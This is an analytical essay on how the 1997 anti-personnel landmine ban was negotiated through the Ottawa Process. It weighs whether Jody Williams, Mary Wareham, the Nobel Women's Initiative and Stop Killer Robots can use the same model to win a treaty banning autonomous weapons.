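# The Nobel Women's Initiative and the landmine ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons

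## How the landmine ban was won

The landmine model is the view that campaigners and willing governments can ban a weapon the way they won the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. They treated mines as a humanitarian problem, built a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), made the weapon disreputable, and negotiated where no single state could block the result. The model matters for autonomous weapons because people who won the mine ban helped start the campaign against them. Jody Williams, the American campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for that work, was the founding chair of the Nobel Women's Initiative, an organisation of women laureates that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012.

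An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". Supporters of a treaty against them usually describe their approach as humanitarian disarmament, which means restricting a weapon because of the harm it does to people rather than to preserve a balance of power between states.

States first took up both mines and autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They have discussed autonomous weapons under it in Geneva since 2014, but according to Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), more than eight years of meetings had not produced even a voluntary commitment. CCW members decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion cited by Human Rights Watch defines as "the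 absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so one state can stop a proposal that every other state supports.

### An ordinary weapon

Before 1990, anti-personnel mines were legal, ordinary military equipment. Armies had used mines since the Crimean War and the American Civil War. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998), a journal article, estimated that more than 100 governments held between 100 and 200 million of them. One of the CCW's protocols limited how armies could use mines but left them legal. In 1997, when an early draft of the ban treaty described mines as excessively injurious and indiscriminate, some governments objected to the implication that they had been breaking international law, and the drafters removed the words.

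The pressure for a ban came from organisations working in countries where wars had ended or paused but the mines were still in the ground. *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999) lists medical, relief, refugee, development, children's and human rights groups, all of which had to rearrange their work around mines. In 1996, Angola's delegate told a UN conference that his country had 15 to 20 million mines, that they killed seven to ten people every day, and that a third of the country was mined, with some of its best farmland out of use. Totals like these were estimates, and Finland later disputed the statistics then in wide use, but nobody seriously disputed that mines were injuring people.

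A handful of NGOs began to coordinate in late 1991 and early 1992, and in October 1992 they formally launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), with Williams as coordinator. From the start it demanded a total ban, while governments were used to discussing better rules for laying mines. The campaign had no central office or secretariat. Member groups agreed on strategy at regular meetings, kept in touch largely by fax and telephone, and otherwise ran their own national campaigns. By 1999 the coalition had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries.

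### The failure in Geneva

Governments had a chance to respond at the CCW's first Review Conference, which France had asked for in 1993. By the time it met, the UN Secretary-General, the UN's refugee and children's agencies and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) all wanted a total ban. Human Rights Watch places the conference in 1994 and 1995, but the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) lists sessions in Vienna from 25 September to 13 October 1995 and in Geneva from 15 to 19 January and 22 April to 3 May 1996.

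The Vienna talks ended without agreement on mines. In a press release, the United Nations (1996) attributed this to the large number of proposals and too little time, with particular difficulty over technical terms, national military perspectives and existing stocks. In Geneva, delegates adopted an amended mines protocol that extended the rules to civil wars, prohibited mines that detectors cannot find, and required mines outside fenced and marked areas to destroy or deactivate themselves. But governments could delay the technical requirements for years, and the Swiss delegate calculated that these would not apply for another 11 or 12 years. Mexico, which with 34 other states had proposed a ban on production, transfer and use, expected 260,000 new victims before the protocol had even its limited effects.

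The consensus rule only partly explains this outcome, though Human Rights Watch, drawing on an earlier author, attributes it above all to that rule. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), the conference president, Johan Molander of Sweden, told the closing session that a growing number of states favoured a ban but that "the probable majority" did not, and that many considered mines indispensable. A vote at the conference would probably have gone against a ban too, so its supporters needed a meeting with different participants as well as a different rule.

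In October 1995 the same conference did adopt, by consensus, a protocol against lasers designed to blind. China's delegate called it the first prohibition of an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it. So the CCW could ban a weapon when no state objected strongly enough to block the ban.

### Canada's challenge

More than 40 states supported a total ban by May 1996. The ICBL had spent that spring in Geneva encouraging pro-ban governments to meet as a group. At the closing session in Geneva, Canada's delegate, Mark Moher, announced that Canada would invite them to Ottawa later that year.

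They met there from 3 to 5 October 1996. Accounts differ on how many came. Moher (1996), in *Letter dated 16 October 1996 from the Representative and Ambassador of Canada*, told the United Nations that 50 participating states had endorsed the meeting's declaration. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were in the ICRC's delegation at the later negotiations, list all 50 by name in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, along with 24 official observers. Human Rights Watch's figure of 75 "pro-ban states" seems to add the two groups together, which would count Russia, India and Pakistan as ban supporters although they were observers.

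Canada admitted as full participants only states that had endorsed a draft declaration in favour of a ban. The declaration cautiously called for an agreement at the "earliest possible" date. Then, closing the meeting, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy invited all governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, although no text had been negotiated. The ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL supported him at once, but the governments had not expected the invitation, and Williams recalls that it horrified even those that truly wanted a ban. But they had just endorsed the goal and could hardly object to a deadline.

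What followed became known as the Ottawa Process.

| Date | Place | Governments | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50 participants, 24 observers | Ottawa Declaration; Axworthy's challenge |
| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Contents of a treaty |
| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | Verification |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels | 156, of which 97 signed the declaration | Brussels Declaration; Austrian draft sent on to Oslo |
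| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo | 90 participants, 32 observers | Negotiation and adoption |
| 3–4 December 1997 | Ottawa | 121 signatories | Signature |

There was also a conference in Johannesburg in May. Between meetings, a small core group of governments steered the process. It included Canada, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Austria drafted the treaty and circulated three versions in about six months. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly also gave the process some backing by adopting a resolution, proposed by the United States, that urged states to pursue a binding agreement against mines. More than 150 states voted in favour, none voted against and ten abstained.

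The United States nevertheless preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms treaties. One advantage of this forum was that it included the big mine producers. But it worked by consensus, and according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, more than half of the Conference's 61 members had not committed to signing a ban. This gave the core group governments a reason to stay away, at least until they had a treaty text.

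Much of the argument in 1997 was over the word "primarily". The amended CCW protocol defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it, and the ICRC feared that a government could keep such a mine by claiming it had some other primary purpose. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed for the word to be removed. Opinion in Vienna was about evenly divided, but the most active governments were persuaded, and Austria removed "primarily" from its second draft in March.

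The ban's supporters disagreed about verification. Germany wanted inspections similar to those in arms control treaties. Mexico thought such inspections were impractical and out of place in a humanitarian treaty. The supporters agreed that each government would report on itself every year and that a majority of members could send fact-finding missions.

### The rules in Oslo

Norway, the host of the final negotiation, announced draft rules of procedure at the end of the Brussels conference. Full participants had to have endorsed the Brussels Declaration, thereby accepting in advance a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stocks and the aim of signing a treaty by the end of the year. Other states could attend as observers without a vote, like the UN agencies, the ICRC and the ICBL. If the participants could not reach consensus on a question of substance, a two-thirds majority could decide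 it.

Norway took the voting rule from the conference that negotiated the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. Maslen and Herby therefore see the rule as a return to the older way of making the laws of war, which the CCW had departed from.

*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report from the conference, cites the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, as saying that the participants never voted. But the possibility of a vote allowed Selebi to look for the majority position without waiting for everyone to agree, one participant told Velin. According to Human Rights Watch, the two-thirds rule applied to substantive changes to the draft text. The Austrian draft was already a strong ban, so a government that wanted an exception needed the support of two-thirds of the participants.

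This put the African states in a strong position. Many had mines in their own soil and wanted a ban with no exceptions. Velin reports that together they were numerous enough to deny any concession a two-thirds majority, but Velin's list of participants has only 26 of them among the 90. If all 90 had voted, blocking an amendment would have taken 31 votes, so the African states needed five others. They had those votes because Mexico, Norway, Austria and most of the core group also opposed exceptions.

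The entry rule required only a pledge to negotiate a ban. Japan, Spain, Venezuela and Kuwait all took part fully while doubting whether they would sign, and Venezuela wanted to keep the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances. A government could also make the pledge and then try to weaken the ban during the negotiations. The other participants relied on the voting rule to prevent this, and the most important government they used it against was the United States.

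### The American demands

The United States announced only on 18 August that it would come to Oslo as a full participant. It wanted an exemption for mines in Korea, a definition that would protect certain American anti-tank weapons, and stronger transparency measures. According to Velin, it also wanted a right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked.

The anti-tank demand concerned the draft's wording on "anti-handling devices", which set off an anti-tank mine or protect it when someone tampers with it. The United States had systems that scattered anti-tank mines from the air, along with anti-personnel mines to keep enemy soldiers from clearing them. The draft permitted an anti-handling device if it was part of the anti-tank mine, attached to it or placed under it. American negotiators proposed adding "or near", so that the anti-personnel mines in these systems would count as anti-handling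 devices. One negotiator compared this to painting the word "dog" on the side of a cow. The change would have kept three weapon systems legal.

When the Korean exemption failed, the American delegation asked instead for a nine-year delay before certain obligations applied. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American requests, and Japan also wanted a delay. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Bill Clinton late at night to discuss dropping every American request except the delay, which infuriated the ICBL. The United States still withdrew on the last working day. According to Velin, it did so because it would have lost a vote.

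Clinton's public defence of his refusal to sign, on 17 September, had some merit. The mines in Korea lay in a strip with no civilians, facing a North Korean army of a million, so they did not add to the harm to civilians that the treaty addressed. The treaty also banned the American method of protecting anti-tank mines while permitting other countries' methods.

There was a practical argument against making a concession to the United States. Delegates said informally that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, however much the text was changed to suit Washington. A concession would therefore have gained one large signatory while setting a precedent for every other government with a difficult border. Axworthy said that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

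The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997. It bans the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and allows no reservations. Each member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, with extensions for badly affected countries. Maslen and Herby credit Selebi, who finished the negotiation early, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. Diana had campaigned against mines and died the day before the conference opened, a coincidence that no later campaign can plan for.

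Governments returned to Ottawa on 3 and 4 December to sign the treaty, as Axworthy had asked. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* counts 122 signatories. The United Nations' depositary register, *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, lists 121 on those two days and Kenya on 5 December, which probably explains the difference. Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified the treaty when they signed it.

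By then the ICBL and Williams had won the Nobel Peace Prize, which the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced on 10 October. The Committee praised the campaign's work with small and medium-sized countries, and added that it might prove decisive "as a model for similar processes in the future".

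## The case for repeating it, as Williams and Wareham make it

Williams took up the Committee's remark in a 1999 article whose full title ends with the question "a model for disarmament initiatives?" She thought the mine campaign was such a model. She attributed the ban to a partnership between NGOs and small and medium-sized governments, and wrote that such a partnership could be a new kind of "superpower".

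Twelve years later, Williams (2011) wrote *Borderless Battlefield*, which was mostly about American drone strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere. In it, she also called for an outright ban on weapons that could attack with no person operating them. She wanted the ban in place before such weapons reached the international market and set off an arms race.

### The Nobel Women's Initiative

Williams and five other women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize founded the Nobel Women's Initiative in January 2006. The group uses the prestige of the prize to draw attention to women working for peace, justice and equality, and autonomous weapons are one of its many subjects.

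On 19 October 2012 the Initiative and six other organisations met in New York and agreed to form the coalition now named Stop Killer Robots. The coalition's *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) lists the other six as Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Pugwash Conferences (scientists who oppose weapons of mass destruction) and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The seven became the coalition's steering committee, and two more organisations had joined them by the public launch in London in April 2013.

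The Initiative, in particular, brought Nobel laureates to the campaign. In May 2014, at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, Williams presented a statement in favour of a pre-emptive ban, endorsed by more than 20 Peace Prize winners. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), seven of the signatories, including Williams, were members of the Initiative. The ICBL, itself a laureate, also signed, as did Desmond Tutu and the former presidents Lech Walesa and F.W. de Klerk.

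The Initiative itself has published little about how campaigners could win a ban. Much of its material on the subject consists of profiles of individuals, such as *Meet Wanda Muñoz, Mexico*, an interview from the COVID-19 pandemic. Muñoz worked with mine victims and then on the cluster munitions treaty before joining the campaign on autonomous weapons. The strategy described below is therefore that of Williams, Wareham and the coalition, to which the Initiative has mainly contributed its name and its members.

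Since 2021 the Nobel Women's Initiative appears to have done little on autonomous weapons. Williams still chairs it, and its page *Jody Williams* includes "killer robots" among her causes, but the page's long list of press coverage has only one item since 2021 that is recognisably about them, a German article from February 2024 headed "One cannot surrender to a machine". The statements it issued between October 2025 and July 2026 concern Afghanistan, Iran, Sudan, Syria, Ukraine and the imprisoned laureate Narges Mohammadi, and none has autonomous weapons in its title.

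### The people who moved across

Mary Wareham, a New Zealander, did more than anyone else to carry the method from the landmine campaign to the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Anti-personnel landmines* (Wareham, 1995), her master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, examined the political, security and humanitarian considerations affecting a possible ban, two years before the ban was agreed. She then worked as a researcher for the New Zealand parliament and, in 1996 and 1997, for the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, where she helped Williams coordinate the ICBL.

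According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she joined the organisation in 1998 and set up Landmine Monitor, which checks whether governments are keeping to the Mine Ban Treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she worked for Oxfam New Zealand and contributed to the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. She coordinated Stop Killer Robots from its beginning in 2012 until March 2021, and she now manages the arms programme at Human Rights Watch.

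The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize went to Williams and to the ICBL as an organisation. Wareham worked for the ICBL but was not herself a recipient, although Collective 20, a group of writers who interviewed her during the pandemic, mistakenly introduced her as one. In that interview, Wareham said her division had been concerned about autonomous weapons for years but had lacked the time and money to work on them until 2011.

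The campaigns had other links. Steve Goose, director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, was chairing the ICBL when he became a spokesman for the new coalition in 2013. A photograph from Oslo in September 1997 shows him working with Williams and Wareham on responses to the draft mine treaty. Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011.

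Several organisations made the same move. Stop Killer Robots' *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) describes Mines Action Canada as the ICBL's Canadian partner, and credits another steering committee member, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, with a central role in persuading Japan to join the mine treaty. By October 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), the committee also included a Latin American network whose representative came from the Colombian campaign against mines. Human Rights Watch (2015) described the coalition as "modeled on" the campaigns against mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

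These campaigners had seen the method work on landmines and again on cluster munitions, so their confidence in it is understandable. They also invented it, and most of the testimony in its favour comes from them.

### How the ban is supposed to come about

Williams and Wareham have made roughly the following argument, in pieces, over more than twenty years. Campaigners who understand a weapon's effects earn credibility with governments, and a loose coalition takes their case into many countries. Stigma makes the weapon hard for governments to defend. Small and medium-sized states form a core group and, if a single state can block them in one forum, they negotiate in another. The treaty they write then sets a norm that puts pressure even on states that don't join.

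In her 1999 account, Williams attributes the landmine campaign's credibility to field work. NGOs working among minefields gathered their own facts about mines, and governments came to rely on them. The new coalition could not copy this in 2013, because there were no victims to treat and no land to clear. Instead it drew on roboticists, lawyers and *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It argued mainly that machines would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that nobody would clearly be responsible when they killed the wrong people.

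These were predictions, and governments could answer them with their own. Williams's *Killer Robots*, an essay for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, reports that states developing the weapons expect better technology to make the objections obsolete. States had also called a ban "premature" because the technology was so complex. Williams (2015), in *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, replied that she did not have to be a nuclear physicist to see why nuclear weapons should be banned. That is a fair answer to anyone who would leave the question to engineers, but it makes the case depend on a moral judgement that anyone can make or reject. In the 1990s, by contrast, the campaigners had known things that most governments did not.

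The two sides also disagreed about who counted as an expert. All 18 experts invited to speak at the CCW meeting in May 2014 were men. Williams wrote in *Foreign Policy* that officials had privately told the coalition there were "no suitable women to fill the slots". The coalition had gender-balanced panels at its own events on the same topics.

#### The coalition

Williams valued the ICBL's loose structure because there was no headquarters to dictate to the members or to be relied on to do their work for them. Members exchanged news so constantly that the ICBL often heard of developments before governments did, and governments came to it for information.

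Stop Killer Robots has come closer to matching the ICBL's geographical spread than its size. The ICBL had 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries by 1999. Stop Killer Robots had 48 in 23 countries at the end of 2013, and its *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November 2024* (2024) claimed more than 250 in over 70 countries. The new coalition has also kept up the practice of collecting information. Its *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019) counts 93 countries that had commented on the subject since 2013 and quotes dozens of their statements at length.

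Stop Killer Robots is more centralised than the ICBL was, though. Williams was the ICBL's only staff member. Stop Killer Robots began with a steering committee that made its decisions and a coordinator from Human Rights Watch, and by 2019 it had a "Silicon Valley lead" to deal with technology companies. It later advertised on its *Latest news* page for an executive director, a post Nicole van Rooijen now holds. Williams's warnings about headquarters apply to this arrangement. Membership has grown, which suggests that the arrangement has not put organisations off, but the membership figures don't measure how much work each organisation does.

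#### Stigma

In her 1999 article, Williams wrote that the ICBL had created "public awareness and political will", without which governments could not have risen to Canada's challenge and negotiated the treaty. She did not use the word "stigma". The new coalition, Stop Killer Robots, is more explicit, with a chapter in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) on raising public awareness and "building stigma on autonomous weapons systems".

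Williams and Wareham both argued for a treaty banning autonomous weapons at a press conference at the UN in New York on 21 October 2019. Williams said the weapons were "crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon", according to Military Times' *Nobel laureate wants to kill off killer robots* (2019). Wareham, in UNifeed's *UN / KILLER ROBOTS* (2019), said that no country was vigorously advocating the weapons and that most of those investing in them denied planning to build them. She asked what, in that case, was the problem with a treaty.

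The question uses governments' embarrassment to put pressure on them, which is how stigma is meant to work. Yet Wareham also said that day that China, South Korea and Israel were investing heavily in increasingly autonomous weapons, and that the United States and Russia had been the main obstacles at the last round of talks. A government can be too embarrassed to praise a weapon and still want the option of having it. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubt that campaigners can stigmatise autonomous weapons as they did mines.

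Wareham told Collective 20 that the burden of proof lies with developers, who must explain how a person controls the weapon and why a ban should exempt it. "That's how it's worked in the past treaties", she said. It did in Oslo, under the two-thirds rule. In the CCW the burden falls on supporters of a ban, because they have to persuade everyone. This part of the argument therefore assumes that the negotiations have moved to a forum with different rules.

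Williams adds in her Georgetown essay that moratoriums and national laws can build momentum while there is no treaty. She cites as progress the European Parliament's April 2019 decision to keep EU defence money away from such weapons, a poll in which 61 per cent of respondents supported a ban, and the 30 countries that had called for one. That was fewer than the 40 or more countries that supported a mine ban when Canada announced the Ottawa meeting.

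#### A core group and another forum

Williams recalled that the ICBL's first meetings with pro-ban governments, in the spring of 1996, felt tentative, and that some campaigners feared the governments would "hijack" the process to weaken the ban. At the 2019 press conference, which Austria's UN mission co-sponsored, she called for a similar bloc of governments, "a core group willing to take on the big guys".

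A similar group now exists. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of a November 2026 push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Mexico were also in the core group for the mine treaty. But the seven were asking the CCW for permission to negotiate, which Canada had not done in 1996.

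In 1999 Williams counted Canada's willingness to step outside normal diplomacy among the main reasons for the landmine ban's success, and thought a consensus rule would "inevitably" have gutted the treaty. The new coalition was more open to the CCW at first. In November 2013, only seven months after the coalition's London launch, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Campaigners following the decision applauded with relief, since any one government could have blocked it. The coalition wrote at the time that it did not much matter whether a treaty came from the CCW or from outside the UN. Wareham later said the United States had put the talks in the CCW "because they thought they could control it".

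Campaigners gradually lost patience with the CCW. In April 2015 Williams still hoped that it would act as it had on blinding lasers. That October she complained of "unfocussed" discussions and asked for formal ones. At the 2019 press conference Wareham described two ways around the CCW. The UN General Assembly could adopt a resolution to start negotiations, or one country could start them itself, as Canada had for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. The next month Stop Killer Robots (2019) told a CCW meeting that two weeks of talks a year were "completely insufficient" and urged governments to look for ways to advance the discussion elsewhere.

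By the time of the Georgetown essay, Williams was predicting that the treaty would "end up being negotiated outside of the UN" unless the CCW changed dramatically. Wareham was less concerned about the venue. She told Collective 20 that she had seen treaties negotiated in a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo, and that the UN would have a role at the end in any case.

Governments have made some progress through the General Assembly. According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons there in November 2025. More than 150 had voted for the 1996 resolution on mines, and 121 governments signed a treaty a year later, but only because Canada had already set a date. Nobody had set a date for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 21 November 2026, when the CCW's latest Review Conference ended without agreeing to negotiate one. Løvold (2026) reported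 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

#### The states that stay out

Williams and Wareham have said least about the last step. In 1999 Williams cited the rise in signatories from 121 to 135 in less than two years as a sign of momentum, and she expected mines to disappear from the world's arsenals. Campaigners had taken on recruiting the remaining governments and watching for violations, which was the purpose of Wareham's Landmine Monitor.

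Wareham's evidence is that mines had claimed hundreds of thousands of victims before 1997 and that the numbers had declined steadily since. One would expect this decline if the treaty worked, but its members were also clearing their minefields and destroying their stocks, which would reduce casualties even if the treaty had no effect on anyone else. To show that the norm influences countries that haven't joined the treaty, one would have to look at how those countries behave.

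### A ban before the weapon spreads

Stop Killer Robots differs most from the landmine campaign in its timing. It set out to ban a weapon before armies had it, whereas mines had been in use for more than a century when governments banned them. This was part of the attraction for Wareham, who told Collective 20 that she still felt guilty about the people mines had injured or killed before the treaty, and that with autonomous weapons she had some hope of acting in time.

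In *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (October 2015), Williams made a strategic argument for a ban. She argued that no army could call autonomous weapons necessary, because none had yet fielded them. Once armies had them, "military necessity will have been created", along with an arms race. The mine negotiations support her point. The United States defended its mines in Korea as something its soldiers already depended on, and a government cannot easily say that about a weapon it has never used.

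However, the precedent for an early ban is blinding lasers, which the CCW banned by consensus. The landmine ban is the precedent for bypassing governments that object. In neither case did states ban a weapon in advance against the wishes of the countries developing it, which is what Williams and Wareham came to propose after giving up on the CCW.

The time for an early ban may also have passed. When Collective 20 interviewed her, Wareham thought the weapons were "on the borderline". She excluded existing defences such as Israel's Iron Dome from the proposed ban but included the Harpy and Harop, munitions that circle an area before attacking, which Israel was already selling abroad. In November 2024 Stop Killer Robots told the CCW that weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" were in use in conflicts. If Williams was right in 2015, the armies using these weapons will now defend them as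 necessary. But campaigners can begin to document actual harm, as the mine campaign did from the start.

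## Can autonomous weapons be stigmatised as landmines were?

Critics called mines barbarous and cowardly in the nineteenth century, but those objections had faded long before 1990. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) describe how campaigners stigmatised mines again, and argue that the same approach is poorly suited to autonomous weapons. They are sympathetic critics, and Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found Stop Killer Robots.

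### How mines became disreputable

The ICRC and two NGOs, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, collected figures from field hospitals. These showed for the first time how many people mines were injuring, and in how many countries. Photographs of people who had lost limbs showed who was being injured. Campaigners also drew attention to the cost of clearance, the farmland that could not be used and the burden on families who had to support survivors.

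Other studies challenged the belief that armies needed mines, finding that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. This mattered because governments can defend a cruel weapon more easily when they can argue that it is necessary.

Campaigners compared mines with weapons of mass destruction because both threatened large numbers of people, killed indiscriminately and could escape their users' control. Most people already thought weapons of mass destruction should never be used, so the comparison supported a total ban on mines rather than better rules for their use.

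The legal argument against landmines was that they violate the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, because a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners also presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". The legal argument holds whatever the proportion of civilian victims, but the emotional appeal came partly from presenting the victims this way. So the stigma was partly a result of the campaigners' skill, which gives some hope to people campaigning against a less obviously terrible weapon.

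### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against blinding lasers and mines. They chose these two because people in the debate often cite them and because states agreed the laser ban inside the CCW and the mine ban outside it. In each case, they look at how the campaigners described the issue, which actors the campaigners mobilised or pressured, and which institution they worked through. Earlier research suggests that a good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and ties the weapon to an existing rule or taboo.

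| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Permanent blindness, which anyone can imagine | Lost limbs; harm to civilians | Machines that cannot tell soldiers from civilians |
| Actors | Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC; limited public campaigning | The ICRC, over a thousand NGOs, Canada | 160 NGOs, scientists and technology workers; 30 states but no leading government |
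| Institution | CCW | CCW, then the Ottawa Process | CCW, with no mandate to negotiate |

They find that coalition-building, expert advice and publicity transfer well from the landmine campaign to one against autonomous weapons. The problems are the choice of forum, which the next section covers, and the description of the weapon.

Both older campaigns succeeded, so comparing them cannot show whether failed campaigns lacked the same ingredients. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot rank the ingredients or say which combinations are enough for success. Their argument about autonomous weapons therefore depends mostly on their reasoning about the weapons themselves.

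### Blinding lasers, banned before use

Blinding lasers are the best evidence that campaigners can stigmatise a weapon before it has victims. In the 1970s delegates discussed lasers among other "future weapons", which made them seem less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland revived the subject in 1986, and the ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions. It mostly persuaded governments with expertise instead of shaming them in public. It argued that blinding a soldier for life causes unnecessary suffering. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for one.

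The resulting 1995 protocol is narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the American position prevailed in a closed meeting. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances, guide munitions and destroy sensors. Rosert and Sauer also note that some variants of the banned weapons had already appeared on the battlefield, so the usual description of a ban "before use" is not quite accurate.

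The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) nevertheless ranks the protocol on blinding laser weapons and the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets among the most successful cases of humanitarian disarmament. It argues that full compliance was possible because armies had not fielded the weapons. Mines Action Canada gave delegates a memorandum on the laser precedent just before the first CCW talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014.

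But the laser protocol required governments to give up very little. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to need fewer personnel, keep working when the enemy jams communications, and react faster than any human operator. A government that believes this has far more to lose from a ban.

### Why the description transfers badly

Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and that a weapon may have it for one task but not for another. Stigma needs a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, but autonomous weapons are not a recognisable kind of object that can be classed as unacceptable. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) makes the same point, although Article 36 helped found the coalition. Its example is an armed drone, which is part of an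 autonomous weapon when a separate computer and sensor system directs it at a target, but not when a human operator does.

Like a ban on autonomous weapons, the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits weapons because of how they work. It covers mines set off by a person's presence but not mines that a soldier detonates by command. For this reason the ICRC calls victim-activated mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". The larger difference is that a mine's trigger is a physical part that an inspector can find, while a drone's may be software.

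Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic injury. They can carry any kind of warhead, so their victims have the same wounds as anyone else hit by that warhead. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer noted that there were no images of victims and no data revealing a crisis. Use in war can produce victims, but their wounds will not show that the weapon was autonomous. A field surgeon could usually identify a mine injury by sight, whereas investigators would probably need the weapon's settings or records, which the attacker holds, to show that a machine chose the target.

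#### The "science fiction" objection

The name "killer robots" gets press attention, usually with a picture of the Terminator. It also makes the weapons sound imaginary, which helps governments that call a treaty premature. Campaigners encouraged this impression. Mines Action Canada ran a petition called "Keep Killer Robots Fiction", and the coalition said in press releases in 2013 and 2014 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". Rosert and Sauer thought that at least one such weapon, the Harpy, already existed.

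The objection has now lost most of its force. In October 2025 the ICRC called the use of autonomous weapons in war "already a reality", although its definition includes mines and anti-missile guns. In November 2026 an Amnesty International programme director said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" (Common Dreams, *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*, 2026). *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 100 countries pressed for a treaty that month, citing AI-powered weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Van Rooijen, the coalition's director, told reporters that the technology on the battlefield included "AI in the targeting cycle".

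Phrases like these also cover software that recommends targets to a person, which the ICRC does not count as an autonomous weapon. The reports are good evidence that armies use AI to find and attack targets, but much weaker evidence that machines are choosing which people to kill.

#### Better technology

Campaigners against autonomous weapons borrowed the landmine campaign's argument that the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Like some governments, Rosert and Sauer think that technical progress could solve this problem, and that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the laws of war as well as remotely operated ones, or better.

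Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) had already replied to this argument. It said that distinguishing a fighter from a civilian means reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, and that it was "not credible to assume a solution will be found". Part of its reasoning was that people must program machines in advance, which is less convincing now. Sari (2026) describes machine-learning systems that combine several streams of data in real time to recognise targets in changing conditions. Recognising a vehicle is easier than recognising a soldier who wants to surrender, but a campaign that depends on machines staying bad at the harder task is taking a large risk.

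Human Rights Watch gave a better reply, that armies would not confine autonomous weapons to situations where they were safe. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could fire them lawfully at an isolated target in a desert, but armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

### Dignity and public opinion

Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners lead with human dignity. The argument is that a machine that decides who dies treats a person as an object, and that greater accuracy does not make this acceptable. Campaigners had already used this argument by 2014, but mostly alongside legal arguments.

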